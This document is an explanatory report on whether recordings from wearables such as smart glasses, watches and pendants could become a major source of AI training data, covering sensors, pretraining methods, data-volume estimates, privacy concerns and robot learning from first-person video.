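# Wearable and ambient sensor data as a source of AI training data

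## What do wearables record, and what does it mean to train a model on it?

A wearable is a device worn on the body that records the wearer, the surroundings or both. Wearables include smart glasses, watches, rings, pendants and cameras on a head strap or chest mount. Glasses and cameras mostly record the scene in front of the wearer and what people nearby say. Watches and rings mostly record the wearer's pulse, movement, skin temperature and sleep. A pendant usually carries a microphone and sometimes a camera. Most buyers want these devices to take pictures, count steps or talk to an AI assistant. AI developers are interested in the recordings themselves, because models learn from examples and the recordings include examples of things that people rarely write down, such as how a hand closes round a cup or how heart rate changes during a night of poor sleep. The question is whether such recordings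 could become a major source of training data.

### What the sensors register

Seven kinds of sensor produce most of the data.

| Sensor | What it registers | What developers derive from it |
|---|---|---|
| Outward-facing camera | Light from the scene in front of the wearer | Objects, places, other people, the wearer's hands at work |
| Eye-tracking cameras | Small images of both eyes | Where the wearer is looking |
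| Microphones | Sound around the wearer | Speech, and who is speaking |
| Motion sensor | Acceleration and, in many devices, rotation | Steps, gestures, head movement, restlessness at night |
| Optical heart sensor | Changes in reflected light as blood pulses under the skin | Heart rate, its variation from beat to beat, blood oxygen |
| Skin-conductance sensor | How easily a tiny current passes across the skin | Arousal of the nervous system |
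| Skin thermometer | Temperature at the wrist or finger | Daily rhythm and departures from it |

Few products, if any, carry all seven. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 models of glasses and headsets, almost all of which have a camera, a motion sensor and microphones. Eye tracking and depth cameras appear on research-oriented hardware such as Microsoft's HoloLens 2. Consumer models are simpler. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve released between September 2023 and June 2026. All twelve have three to six microphones, and the eleven with a disclosed camera resolution have 8 to 16 megapixels, about the same as a phone. Consumer glasses therefore record video, sound and head movement, but not much about the body.

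Aria Gen 2, a pair of glasses that Meta makes for researchers, carries many kinds of sensors. Meta's *Aria Gen 2 Pilot Dataset* contains recordings from a woman and three friends who wore the glasses while cooking, cleaning, eating, playing and walking outside. One colour camera takes ten frames a second, four other cameras take thirty, and two more film the eyes. The motion sensors take 800 readings a second and the optical heart sensor takes 128. A contact microphone separates the wearer's voice from everyone else's, and the glasses also log position, air pressure and nearby Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signals.

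A watch produces a much less detailed record. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the data Google keeps from its Fitbit Sense 2 and Pixel Watch 2. The watches have an optical heart sensor, a motion sensor, a skin-conductance sensor, a skin thermometer and an altimeter, which detects stairs and hills from changes in air pressure. To save battery and storage, Google discards the raw readings and keeps 34 summary numbers for each minute. Some of these numbers are estimates. For example, no sensor measures deep sleep, so an algorithm infers it from pulse and wrist movement, and a model trained on the record learns partly from those estimates. The record also leaves out individual heartbeats but includes summaries of how they varied.

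The Aria's colour camera alone records nearly three billion pixels a minute before compression, against 34 numbers a minute on the wrist. But battery life limits today's glasses to recording in bursts, while a watch can log its wearer's life round the clock for months. Gao and colleagues give a typical battery life of nine hours for the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have no display, and 45 minutes for Snap's Spectacles, which have one.

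### How a recording becomes training data

An AI model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly changes these numbers to bring the model's outputs closer to the right answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages for large general-purpose models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower purpose with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Researchers call a model a foundation model if its pretraining was broad enough that others can adapt it to many tasks.

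Pretraining needs so many examples that nobody could label them all by hand. The way round this is to let the recording supply its own answers. With text, the developer withholds the next word and has the model predict it. The same trick works on sensor data, and SensorFM, a model that Google pretrained on watch and fitness-band data from five million people, is a clear case. Each example is one person's day. The 34 measurements, cut into pieces of 20 minutes, make a grid of 2,448 pieces. The training program then hides part of the grid. Sometimes it hides 80 per cent of the pieces at random, sometimes half of the day across every measurement, as though the wearer had taken the watch off, and sometimes half of the measurements for the whole day, as though sensors had failed. The model fills in what is missing, and the program scores it by the average squared error:

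$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\left(x_i - \hat{x}_i\right)^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden values, $x_i$ is the value the watch recorded, and $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's guess. $M$ excludes gaps in the original record because their true values are unknown. To guess a hidden stretch of heart rate well, the model has to capture how heart rate varies with steps, sleep and time of day. It also receives the hour, the day of the week and the day of the year as inputs.

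Developers often train a model on video by giving it some frames and having it predict what follows. Those who build robots commonly also train it to predict where the wearer's hands will go next, using software that estimates the hands' position in each frame. Preparing this data takes more work than preparing a pulse reading. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up that sells first-person video, meaning video from roughly the wearer's viewpoint. The company runs one model over its footage to write descriptions and others to label actions, and ties each description to a moment so that a customer can search for, say, someone gripping a cup. Rick Zhuang of Nvidia, which supplies the underlying models, told Shao that people still have to check cases where objects partly hide the hands or where one action runs into the next. With audio,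 developers can hide slices of sound for the model to restore, or transcribe speech and treat it as text.

A pretrained model is useful mainly for its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents its inputs. The wearable model in *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026), for example, reduces many days of one person's minute-by-minute data to 384 numbers. None of these numbers is labelled "age" or "blood pressure", but a researcher who has a few hundred or a few thousand people with known diagnoses can fit a simple formula that predicts the diagnosis from the embedding. This takes far less labelled data than starting from the raw record.

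Whether more data is worth collecting is a matter for scaling laws, which are measured regular relations between the amount of data, model size or computing power and how well the model does. *HumanScale* (2026) supplies one for first-person video. Its experiments pretrained a model on between 100 and 5,000 hours of such footage, trained it further on robot data, and then measured its error in predicting a robot's actions. The error fell steadily, and roughly followed

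$$L = a - b \ln D$$

where $L$ is the error, $D$ the hours of video, and $a$ and $b$ constants fitted to the results. The logarithm is the important part. Going from 100 hours to 1,000 buys a certain improvement, and buying the same improvement again takes 9,000 more hours. The fit was better for tasks absent from the robot training data ($R^2$ of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect) than for tasks it contained (0.86). The curve had not flattened at 5,000 hours, although it must do so somewhere, because an error cannot drop below zero. Others have gone much further out: according to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a model called DYNA-2 took pretraining on human video to one million hours. A lower prediction error is also not yet a robot that can do the job, which is why *Open-HumanWAM* counts completed tasks instead.

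### Training on someone's data, or answering with it

All of this changes the model's parameters. A company can also give a person's recordings to a finished model so that it can answer that person's questions, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Using a finished model is called inference, and fetching outside information for it while it is being used is called retrieval-augmented generation.

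OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates the difference between using wearable data to answer questions and training a model on it. Since July 2026, users in the United States have been able to connect Apple Health, the iPhone's store of data from watches and fitness apps, and ask ChatGPT how their sleep relates to their workouts. OpenAI states that it does not train its foundation models on the connected data, or on conversations that draw on it, whatever training setting the user has chosen. If the user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, although details that have already entered a conversation remain until the user deletes the conversation. If a model had been trained on the data, deleting the original file would not undo the changes to the model's parameters. Removing the data's influence would require retraining the model without it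 or using special methods.

Only the company's rules keep the two uses apart, since nothing technical stops a developer from saving what users feed in and training on it later. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often gather feedback after release and keep fine-tuning their models. In ChatGPT, conversations that do not use the health data follow the user's ordinary training setting, so one person's chats can fall under both sets of rules.

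A single product can also combine training on health data with running a model on a person's own records. Narayanswamy and colleagues had Google's Gemini write health summaries for 31 people. In one version, Gemini received basic facts such as age, plus daily figures from the wearable. In another, it also received SensorFM's predictions, for instance that the person probably had high blood pressure. Clinicians who did not know which version they were reading rated the summaries with predictions higher. SensorFM had been trained on data from millions of people and was then run on the records of these 31. When a company promises not to "use" health data, it matters which of these two uses it means.

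### Ordinary life and paid work

Ambient recording is continuous or frequent recording of ordinary life. The Fitbit data is ambient because people wore the devices for their own reasons while the sensors recorded their ordinary activity. In paid capture, people earn money for wearing a camera or sensor to collect AI training data. Memories.ai gives contributors a camera weighing under 45 grams that clips to a mount on the head, chest or wrist, and assigns them tasks. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a trial version.

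Paid capture lets the buyer choose the content. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes two examples at Objectways, a company in the southern Indian city of Karur. Staff film themselves chopping onions on a floor fitted out as a three-bedroom house, and other employees screw bottle lids on and off about a hundred times while holding robot-style claws. The company also pays Americans to film their housework, because a robot that has learned to grip the steel plates common in India could shatter a ceramic one. Ambient recording captures this kind of variety without anyone arranging it, but it also captures a lot of tedium and private life. Public collections of everyday first-person recording are small so far. Aria Everyday Activities, one of the better known, has 7.3 hours of recordings from five indoor locations, and Gao and colleagues find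 that long-term recording outside the laboratory is underrepresented.

Some cases fit neither description. At a textile factory in Karur, NPR met Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons for $90 a month and had been told three times to put on a head camera. She was doing her ordinary work, but the camera was there only to collect training data, and nobody had explained that to her. Other workers in India sign up to make such recordings and earn an hourly rate.

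Developers get recordings by three routes. The first is consumer products. Glasses such as the Ray-Ban Meta handle small AI tasks on the frame and rely on a phone or the cloud for larger ones, so pictures and speech leave the device in normal use, and the maker's terms determine whether it may train on them. The second is research programmes that people opt into. Google's five million participants had agreed that it could use their data, with names and other direct identifiers removed, to develop health products. The third is paying people to make recordings, which robot developers rely on. Figure, which builds humanoid robots, pays people to film everyday tasks through its own scheme. The routes overlap, since Google's research volunteers had all bought a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch.

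Whether wearable data is a major source of training data depends partly on the model and partly on the kind of recording. Large general models learn from an immense number of examples from across the internet, so wearable data could be a negligible part of a chatbot's training, yet indispensable to a robot's. First-person video shows physical skill that text describes badly, and developers will pay for it, but every hour needs a camera, a willing wearer and a good deal of processing. People have already recorded huge numbers of hours of physiological signals, but each hour holds little information, most of it about health. Narayanswamy and colleagues point out that the field has no open, web-scale collection because such data is hard to pool and share. The value of audio is the least certain. Much of what people say aloud may add little to the text that models already have, and a microphone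 picks up everyone within earshot, including people who never agreed to be recorded.

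## How much data could wearables supply, compared with text and web video?

Part of the interest in recordings of daily life comes from a worry that AI developers will run out of text. Language models learn mostly from writing on the web, and each larger model has needed far more of it. Recordings from glasses and watches are one possible replacement if text runs short.

### The stock of human text

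Developers count text in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. One token is about 0.8 English words. The best-known estimates of how much text exists come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) puts the indexed web, the pages a search engine can find, at about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The researchers started from roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, then simulated the uncertainty in each number.

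Villalobos and colleagues think a developer would want to train on only 10 to 40 per cent of that text after removing duplicates. But a model can train on the good text several times, which they count as up to a fivefold increase. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a short account of the revised paper, puts the effective stock after both adjustments at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

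Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, the training sets of leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would become about 300 trillion by 2027. Epoch AI's fuller projection, which also allows for limits on computing power, gives a median date of 2028 and an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. *AI in 2030* similarly concludes that a single training run could use up all public human text before 2030.

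These dates have changed before. In 2022 Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It changed its forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections of books and papers, and that repeating data does little harm. The date therefore depends on both how much text exists and how well developers use it.

Developers can also get around a shortage by using synthetic data, which models generate themselves. This works best in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. The model attempts many problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and solutions to produce trillions of tokens of training material. Forethought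 (2026), in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, accepts that the shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, but argues that reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. However, models trained repeatedly on model output tend to become less varied, and *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) lists the loss of linguistic diversity among the main problems with synthetic text.

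Forethought also separates three things a developer can lack: quantity (more of the same), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (skills missing from the data altogether). Its example of missing coverage is how to operate the machines in a factory. The worry about text is mostly about quantity, and reinforcement learning has eased it. A chatbot can't produce factory recordings by writing more text, so the case for wearables is stronger for filling gaps in coverage than for replacing text in bulk. The amount of data they could supply still matters, though, and can be estimated.

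### Video from seven million pairs of glasses

EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) give sales of more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025. The company makes the Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses that carry Meta's technology. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* puts the total since the October 2023 launch at around 9 million. Suppose that 7 million pairs are in use every day, and that everything they record reaches a developer. Both assumptions are generous. Then

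$$\text{hours a year} = 7{,}000{,}000 \times 365 \times h$$

where $h$ is the hours each wearer records in a day. One minute a day gives 43 million hours a year. One hour a day gives 2.6 billion.

| Video | Hours |
|---|---|
| Human video used to pretrain the robot model DYNA-2 | 1 million |
| Glasses at one minute a day, for a year | 43 million |
| YouTube uploads in a year, at 500 hours a minute | 263 million |
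| Glasses at one hour a day, for a year | 2.6 billion |
| YouTube uploads in ten years, at the same rate | 2.6 billion |

Wearers would have to record about six minutes a day to match YouTube's uploads. At an hour a day, they would record a decade's worth of uploads every year. Even at one minute a day, they would record 43 times as much video in a year as the largest first-person training effort mentioned so far.

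The gain from all this video would grow more slowly than the number of hours. If the logarithmic curve in *HumanScale* held far beyond its 5,000 hours, which nobody has shown, each tenfold increase in video would bring the same gain. Going from one million hours to 43 million would bring 1.6 times that gain, and a further sixtyfold increase to 2.6 billion hours would add 1.8 times that gain.

About 19,000 people paid to record six hours a day would produce the same 43 million hours a year as seven million customers supplying one minute a day. The customers' data would be more varied, because it would come from far more homes.

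Sales growth changes the totals less than recording habits do. The market research firm IDC, cited by Gao and colleagues, forecasts that annual shipments of glasses without displays will roughly double between 2026 and 2030, while recording for an hour a day instead of a minute would increase each wearer's recording time sixtyfold. Sales growth for the Meta glasses also slowed in the third quarter of 2026 compared with earlier in the year, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) reports 20% growth in wearables revenue, but that category also includes the company's hearing glasses.

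Cameras are already plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all 7 billion image sensors made in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times as much video as was then on the web. Most people carry a camera in their phone, but camera glasses can record what the wearer sees while both hands are busy.

### Speech from one, ten and a hundred million wearers

The psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues found in 2007 that people speak about 16,000 words a day, and a larger follow-up in 2025 found fewer. Saying 16,000 words takes 100 to 160 minutes at the 100 to 160 words a minute that Villalobos and colleagues take as normal. At 0.8 words a token, 16,000 words is 20,000 tokens. Each wearer would therefore supply 20,000 tokens a day, or 7.3 million a year, if a microphone caught every word, software transcribed it perfectly, and only the wearer's speech counted.

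| Wearers | Tokens a year | Compared with the indexed web (510 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.3 trillion | 1.4% |
| 10 million | 73 trillion | 14% |
| 100 million | 730 trillion | 143% |

A lower daily word count would shrink every row in proportion. At the count used here, a year of speech from a million people would be about half the size of Llama 3's training set, and a hundred million people would speak more words than the indexed web contains in under nine months. Villalobos and colleagues considered paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day, which would yield 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Ten million wearers would speak 58 trillion words a year in the course of ordinary life.

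But raw speech would need filtering, just as web text does. If 10 to 40 per cent of it were usable, as with web text, a hundred million wearers would supply 73 to 290 trillion tokens a year. There is no good reason to expect a share that high, because people write web pages for readers, while much of what they say aloud is routine talk, such as asking where the keys are.

Large stores of private data may go mostly unused in training. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps already hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens of text, twice as many as the indexed web. They doubt that developers will use much of it, because doing so would badly violate people's privacy, invite lawsuits, and require rival companies to pool their data. Each of these objections applies at least as strongly to recorded conversation.

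### Why hours, bytes and tokens do not convert

Villalobos and colleagues convert video to tokens by treating each second as one image and each image as 30 tokens. One estimate puts the information in an image at about three tokens of text, while the software that feeds images to models often uses hundreds, and 30 is roughly the geometric mean. At that rate, glasses recording an hour a day would yield 276 trillion tokens a year, almost exactly the effective stock of text. At three tokens an image the total would be 28 trillion, and at 300 it would be 2,800 trillion, so the match with text depends on the choice of 30.

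Epoch AI's totals vary for the same reason. In the 2024 paper, images and video were too small to change the forecast. In the 2025 report, they might expand the public stock tenfold or more, based on how current models split images into tokens. The 2024 total for web video, 1,350 trillion tokens, also seems to contain an error. Ten years of YouTube at 30 tokens a second comes to 284 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion given in the paper, so the stated assumptions lead to a total of about 4,000 trillion.

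Bytes are a worse measure of how much data there is, because the same film can take up ten or a hundred times more storage depending on how much the software compresses it. Astronomy and genomics together produce several million terabytes a year, which at face value is a thousand times more than all the text, images and video on the web, but most of it is repetition and noise.

The size of a watch dataset also depends on the unit counted. If five million people wore a Fitbit or Pixel Watch for a full year, the 34 measurements a minute from each watch would total 89 trillion numbers, but only 4.5 trillion of the 20-minute pieces that SensorFM reads. Neither figure converts directly into an amount of text. The only fair comparison is how much a model improves at a given task after training on each kind of data, and the result varies by task.

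### From potential hours to usable data

Today's camera glasses record only when the wearer asks. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the two ways to start recording, which are pressing a button on the frame and speaking a command. Photos and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them, for instance with Meta's AI assistant. The minute a day in the calculation above would therefore have to be footage that people chose to record and share.

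Battery life would be the first obstacle to filming all day with the glasses. The nine hours that Gao and colleagues give for the Ray-Ban Meta is for typical use, with the camera mostly off. Meta's audio-only Ray-Bans, announced in September 2026, have no cameras and longer battery life, as TechRadar notes in *Perv glasses no more?* Its VR glasses, due in 2027, weigh about 100 grams because Meta has moved the processor, battery and storage into a puck that clips to a pocket, as Horaczek (2026) explains in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*. Heat also limits recording, because cameras, chips and radios turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, and a frame resting on someone's temples has little surface to shed it.

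The glasses must also store the video and send it through the wearer's phone. At five megabits a second, a moderate rate for compressed high-definition video, an hour takes up 2.25 gigabytes and a nine-hour day about 20. If 7 million wearers each recorded an hour a day, the year's total would be nearly six billion gigabytes. A company would hesitate to pay for moving and keeping all that without knowing which parts were worth having.

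Devices discard most of the signal. Google's watches already do this, and glasses could send a description of a scene instead of the footage. This saves power and protects privacy to some extent, but nobody can later recover what the device discarded.

Repetition further reduces the useful data that remains. The token estimates for video are based on every second being as valuable as a separate photograph. In a first-person recording, ten minutes at a desk is about as valuable as one photograph, and a commuter's hundredth train journey looks much like the ninety-ninth. Developers can remove the duplicates, but only after somebody has recorded, sent and stored them.

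### Devices meant to record all day

Several companies want to record sound and images as continuously as watches record the pulse. Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body* reports that Amazon bought Bee, which makes an AI wristband, in 2025, and that Meta bought Limitless, which makes a pendant that records conversations, that December. Apple is reportedly in the early stages of developing a device with microphones and cameras that is the size of its AirTag tracker, and OpenAI has confirmed that it plans its own device. Such products have done poorly so far. Humane, which sold a camera-equipped AI pin, closed in early 2025.

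Samsung's camera glasses are reportedly due in American shops in mid-December 2026. Every model has a front camera and Google's Gemini assistant, according to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026). The glasses will increase the number of wearable cameras, but the amount of data they supply depends more on whether the cameras stay on than on how many there are.

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was testing prototype glasses, known internally as "super-sensing", that record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer can later ask the AI about anything seen or heard. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that executives had discussed leaving the recording light off while the glasses record, and that Meta declined to comment on internal prototypes. According to IT之家's *Meta正研发“超级感知”智能眼镜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report,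 a software update could bring the feature to glasses that Meta has already sold.

A photo every five seconds for eight hours is 5,760 photos a day. Seven million wearers would take about 15 trillion a year, about seven times as many as Villalobos and colleagues estimate that everyone on Earth takes now. Under one plan, however, Meta would store neither the photos nor the sound. The glasses would extract and upload only metadata, meaning information about what the recording contains. Meta was still discussing whether to train its models on what the glasses collect. The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026) points out that the metadata alone could be used for training, but it would contain much less information than the recordings. A note that someone made tea at ten past eight would help an assistant answer questions about the morning, but it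 would teach a robot very little about lifting a kettle. Photos taken five seconds apart would also miss most of that movement.

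## What has training on first-person video achieved?

Most of the demand for first-person video comes from robot developers. A robot learns a task such as lifting a kettle from examples that pair what the lifter sees with how the hand moves. Developers have very few of these examples because few people had a reason to record their hand movements, whereas language models could start from trillions of words that people had already written for other reasons.

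Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes teleoperation, the usual way to make robot data. A person uses controls to move a robot through a task while a computer records the robot's joint positions and camera views. A model then learns to predict, from the view at each moment, the movement the person made next. The data suits the robot perfectly because that robot made the movements. But every hour of recording occupies a robot and an operator, the operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

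*HumanScale* gives figures for the shortage of robot data. Even a cheap teleoperation station costs about $20,000. Fifty people took a year to collect the 350 hours of DROID, a well-known robot dataset. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, released 700 hours of demonstrations by two-armed robots, the largest open collection of its kind at the time. All public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours, while Egocentric-100K, a single set of first-person video from factory workers, has 100,405. Human video also contains more action per hour. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours of it contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences, compared with 8,000 in 100 hours of robot recordings.

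Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* that operators steer many-jointed robot hands slowly to keep control and protect the hardware. As a result, they note, a model trained on these recordings also works slowly.

First-person video shows a hand closing on a handle, but it lacks the commands a robot needs, which are numbers for where to move its wrist and how far to bend each joint. Much of the research is on ways to supply those numbers or do without them.

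### Turning film of hands into training for a robot

The most direct method is to measure the hands. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Nvidia, measured them in 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software first estimates how the camera moved, then locates 21 points on each hand in every frame. The researchers express the wrist's position relative to where it was at the start of a short stretch of movement, which cancels out the turning of the wearer's head. Another program then finds the joint angles that bring a particular robot hand, which has 22 independent movements, closest to the 21 points without exceeding its limits. This gives an estimated action for every frame, and a vision-language-action model learns to predict the coming actions from the picture and an instruction in words.

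The estimates are noisy, so the team added 829 hours from Apple headsets that track hands precisely. A model trained only on wrist movements, without finger labels, did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early.

Robots with two-fingered grippers need less detail about hands. *Open-HumanWAM* represents each human hand as eight numbers: three for position, four for orientation and one for how far the gripper should open, based on the distance between thumb and index finger. Datasets measure hands from different reference points, so the researchers also converted them all to one system. In a test on 1,000 hours of video, that conversion alone raised the robot's success rate in unfamiliar scenes from 43.2 to 52.2 per cent.

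Hand tracking fails when something hides the hands, and it ignores the rest of the body. "Latent actions" avoid it altogether. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, trained a model on pairs of successive video frames. One half of the model, the encoder, sees both frames and must describe the change between them in just 32 numbers. The other half, the decoder, sees only the earlier frame and those 32 numbers, and must redraw the later frame. Training maximises

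$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(f_{t+1}\mid \hat{a}, f_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\hat{a}\mid f_t, f_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\hat{a})\big)$$

where $f_t$ and $f_{t+1}$ are the two frames, $\hat{a}$ is the set of 32 numbers, $q$ is the encoder and $p(f_{t+1}\mid\hat{a},f_t)$ the decoder. The first term rewards an accurate redrawing. The second, with a small weight $\beta$, penalises the encoder for packing in more information than it needs. Thirty-two numbers cannot hold a picture, so the model does best by using them for whatever moved. When the researchers grouped frame pairs by these numbers, people and robots making the same movement ended up together, although nobody had labelled the movements.

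The team then pretrained a world model on 44,711 hours of video, using the 32 numbers as stand-in action labels. Nvidia defines a world model as one that predicts a future state of the world given some form of action. To adapt the model to a robot, the team replaced the layer that reads the actions and fine-tuned the model on the robot's real commands. In two tests of how closely the predicted video matched real video, pretraining with latent actions produced 88 and 75 per cent of the improvement achieved with precise hand measurements. Pretraining on the same video without action labels produced 58 per cent of that improvement in one test and none in the other.

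Researchers call a model that predicts both the coming frames and the coming movements a world-action model. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, argue that such a model inherits a knowledge of physics from video prediction. Training adds two errors together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the video counts. The models usually start from an existing video generator, which has already learned from ordinary footage how scenes change. Generating video is too slow for a robot that has to react, so many designs use video prediction only during training. *Open-HumanWAM* also includes a version that first generates the future frames and then works out the movements needed to reach them. This version succeeded much more often but responded more slowly.

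### The scaling law

*EgoScale* found the same relation as *HumanScale*, $L = a - b\ln D$, between prediction error $L$ and hours of pretraining video $D$, with its own fitted constants $a$ and $b$. Multiplying the video by ten lowers the error by

$$L(D) - L(10D) = b\ln(10D) - b\ln D = b\ln 10 \approx 2.3\,b$$

$D$ has dropped out of the result, so the gain is the same wherever the tenfold increase starts.

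Zheng and colleagues fitted the line to five models, pretrained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and got $a = 0.024$ and $b = 0.003$ with an almost perfect fit ($R^2 = 0.998$). They define $D$ in hours, but then the error would reach zero at about 3,000 hours, so $D$ is presumably in thousands of hours. With $D$ in thousands of hours, the line gives the following figures.

| Hours of video | Error on the fitted line | Extra hours since the row above | Drop in error |
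|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0240 | | |
| 10,000 | 0.0171 | 9,000 | 0.0069 |
| 100,000 | 0.0102 | 90,000 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0033 | 900,000 | 0.0069 |

The last two rows go beyond the range the team measured, and the line would reach zero at 3 million hours. Zheng and colleagues report no evidence of diminishing returns. Returns are constant for each tenfold increase in hours, but each additional hour helps less, so an extra hour at 20,000 hours helps a twentieth as much as one at 1,000.

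*HumanScale* shows that the gains from more video can be small. When pretraining increased from 100 to 5,000 hours of human video, the error fell from 0.0080 to 0.0067 on the 15 tasks in the robot demonstrations and from 0.0234 to 0.0204 on 25 new ones. Fifty times as much video therefore cut the error on new tasks by about an eighth. On those tasks, the 5,000-hour model's error was 24 per cent below that of a model without this pretraining, which implies that the first 100 hours reduced the error slightly more than the next 4,900 did.

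For comparison, the researchers pretrained the same model on up to 5,000 hours of teleoperated robot recordings instead of human video. On familiar tasks the scores were close, at 0.0071 with robot data and 0.0067 with human video (lower is better). On new tasks, the score with robot data stayed at about 0.025 however much of it they used, while the score with human video ended roughly 20 per cent lower. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of human video, since laboratories film the same few benches. They had also selected their human video from a pool of more than 800,000 hours for the range of objects, skills and places it covered, which gave it an advantage.

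Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, trained its DYNA-2 model on up to a million hours of human video. According to gmagazine's summary of the company's technical report of August 2026, the researchers drew sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours from one collection, with the same mixture of sources in each. The results fit a power law, in which each tenfold increase in video cuts the error by a constant percentage. On human video the fit is $L = 0.0691\,D^{-0.0184}$, where $L$ is the error and $D$ the amount of training video, a cut of about 4 per cent. On recordings of 39 robot tasks, from robots the model had never seen, it is $L = 0.306\,D^{-0.0713}$, a cut of about 15 per cent. Over a range as short as Zheng's, a power law is hard to tell apart from Zheng's type of curve, but it is more believable over a long range because it never reaches zero. The improvement was less smooth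 than the formula suggests, with most of the drop in robot error falling between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

### From lower error to finished tasks

Developers can measure prediction error cheaply on stored recordings, but it does not always move in step with success at the task.

In *EgoScale*, training on more first-person human video improved robots' performance. The team fine-tuned its models on robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and tested them on five dexterous tasks: rolling a shirt, sorting cards, lifting fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 after 20,000. Each model attempted each task only ten to sixteen times, so the individual scores are rough, but the trend was consistent.

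For the paper's most striking result, the researchers added a training stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. It used video of people (50 hours) and robots (4 hours) doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching camera positions. The robot then folded a shirt with 88 per cent success after the model had trained on only one robot demonstration of the task, along with 100 human demonstrations recorded to match the robot's view. Versions that lacked either the large-scale video or the matched recordings failed.

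*HumanScale* also tested a real robot. With unfamiliar objects, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, while a comparison model with no pretraining on robot or human data succeeded in none. The abstract presents this gap alongside the comparison with robot data, but the real-robot trials show only that human video beats starting from a general video generator, not that it beats robot data.

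*Open-HumanWAM* reports a larger test of success rates. The researchers pretrained models on up to 50,000 hours and fine-tuned them on 50 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each in a plain setting. They then ran each task 50 times in that setting and under altered conditions. These are the results for the version that generates future video first.

| First-person video | Plain setting | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height |
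|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 87–89% | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 87–89% | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 87–89% | 73.2% | 42.9% |

More video made no real difference in the plain setting, where the general video generator and the robot demonstrations were already enough. It did help the robot when the surroundings changed, and the gains grew roughly with the logarithm of the hours. Here too the first 100 hours helped a lot, adding 20 points with new backgrounds, while the next 49,900 hours added 24.

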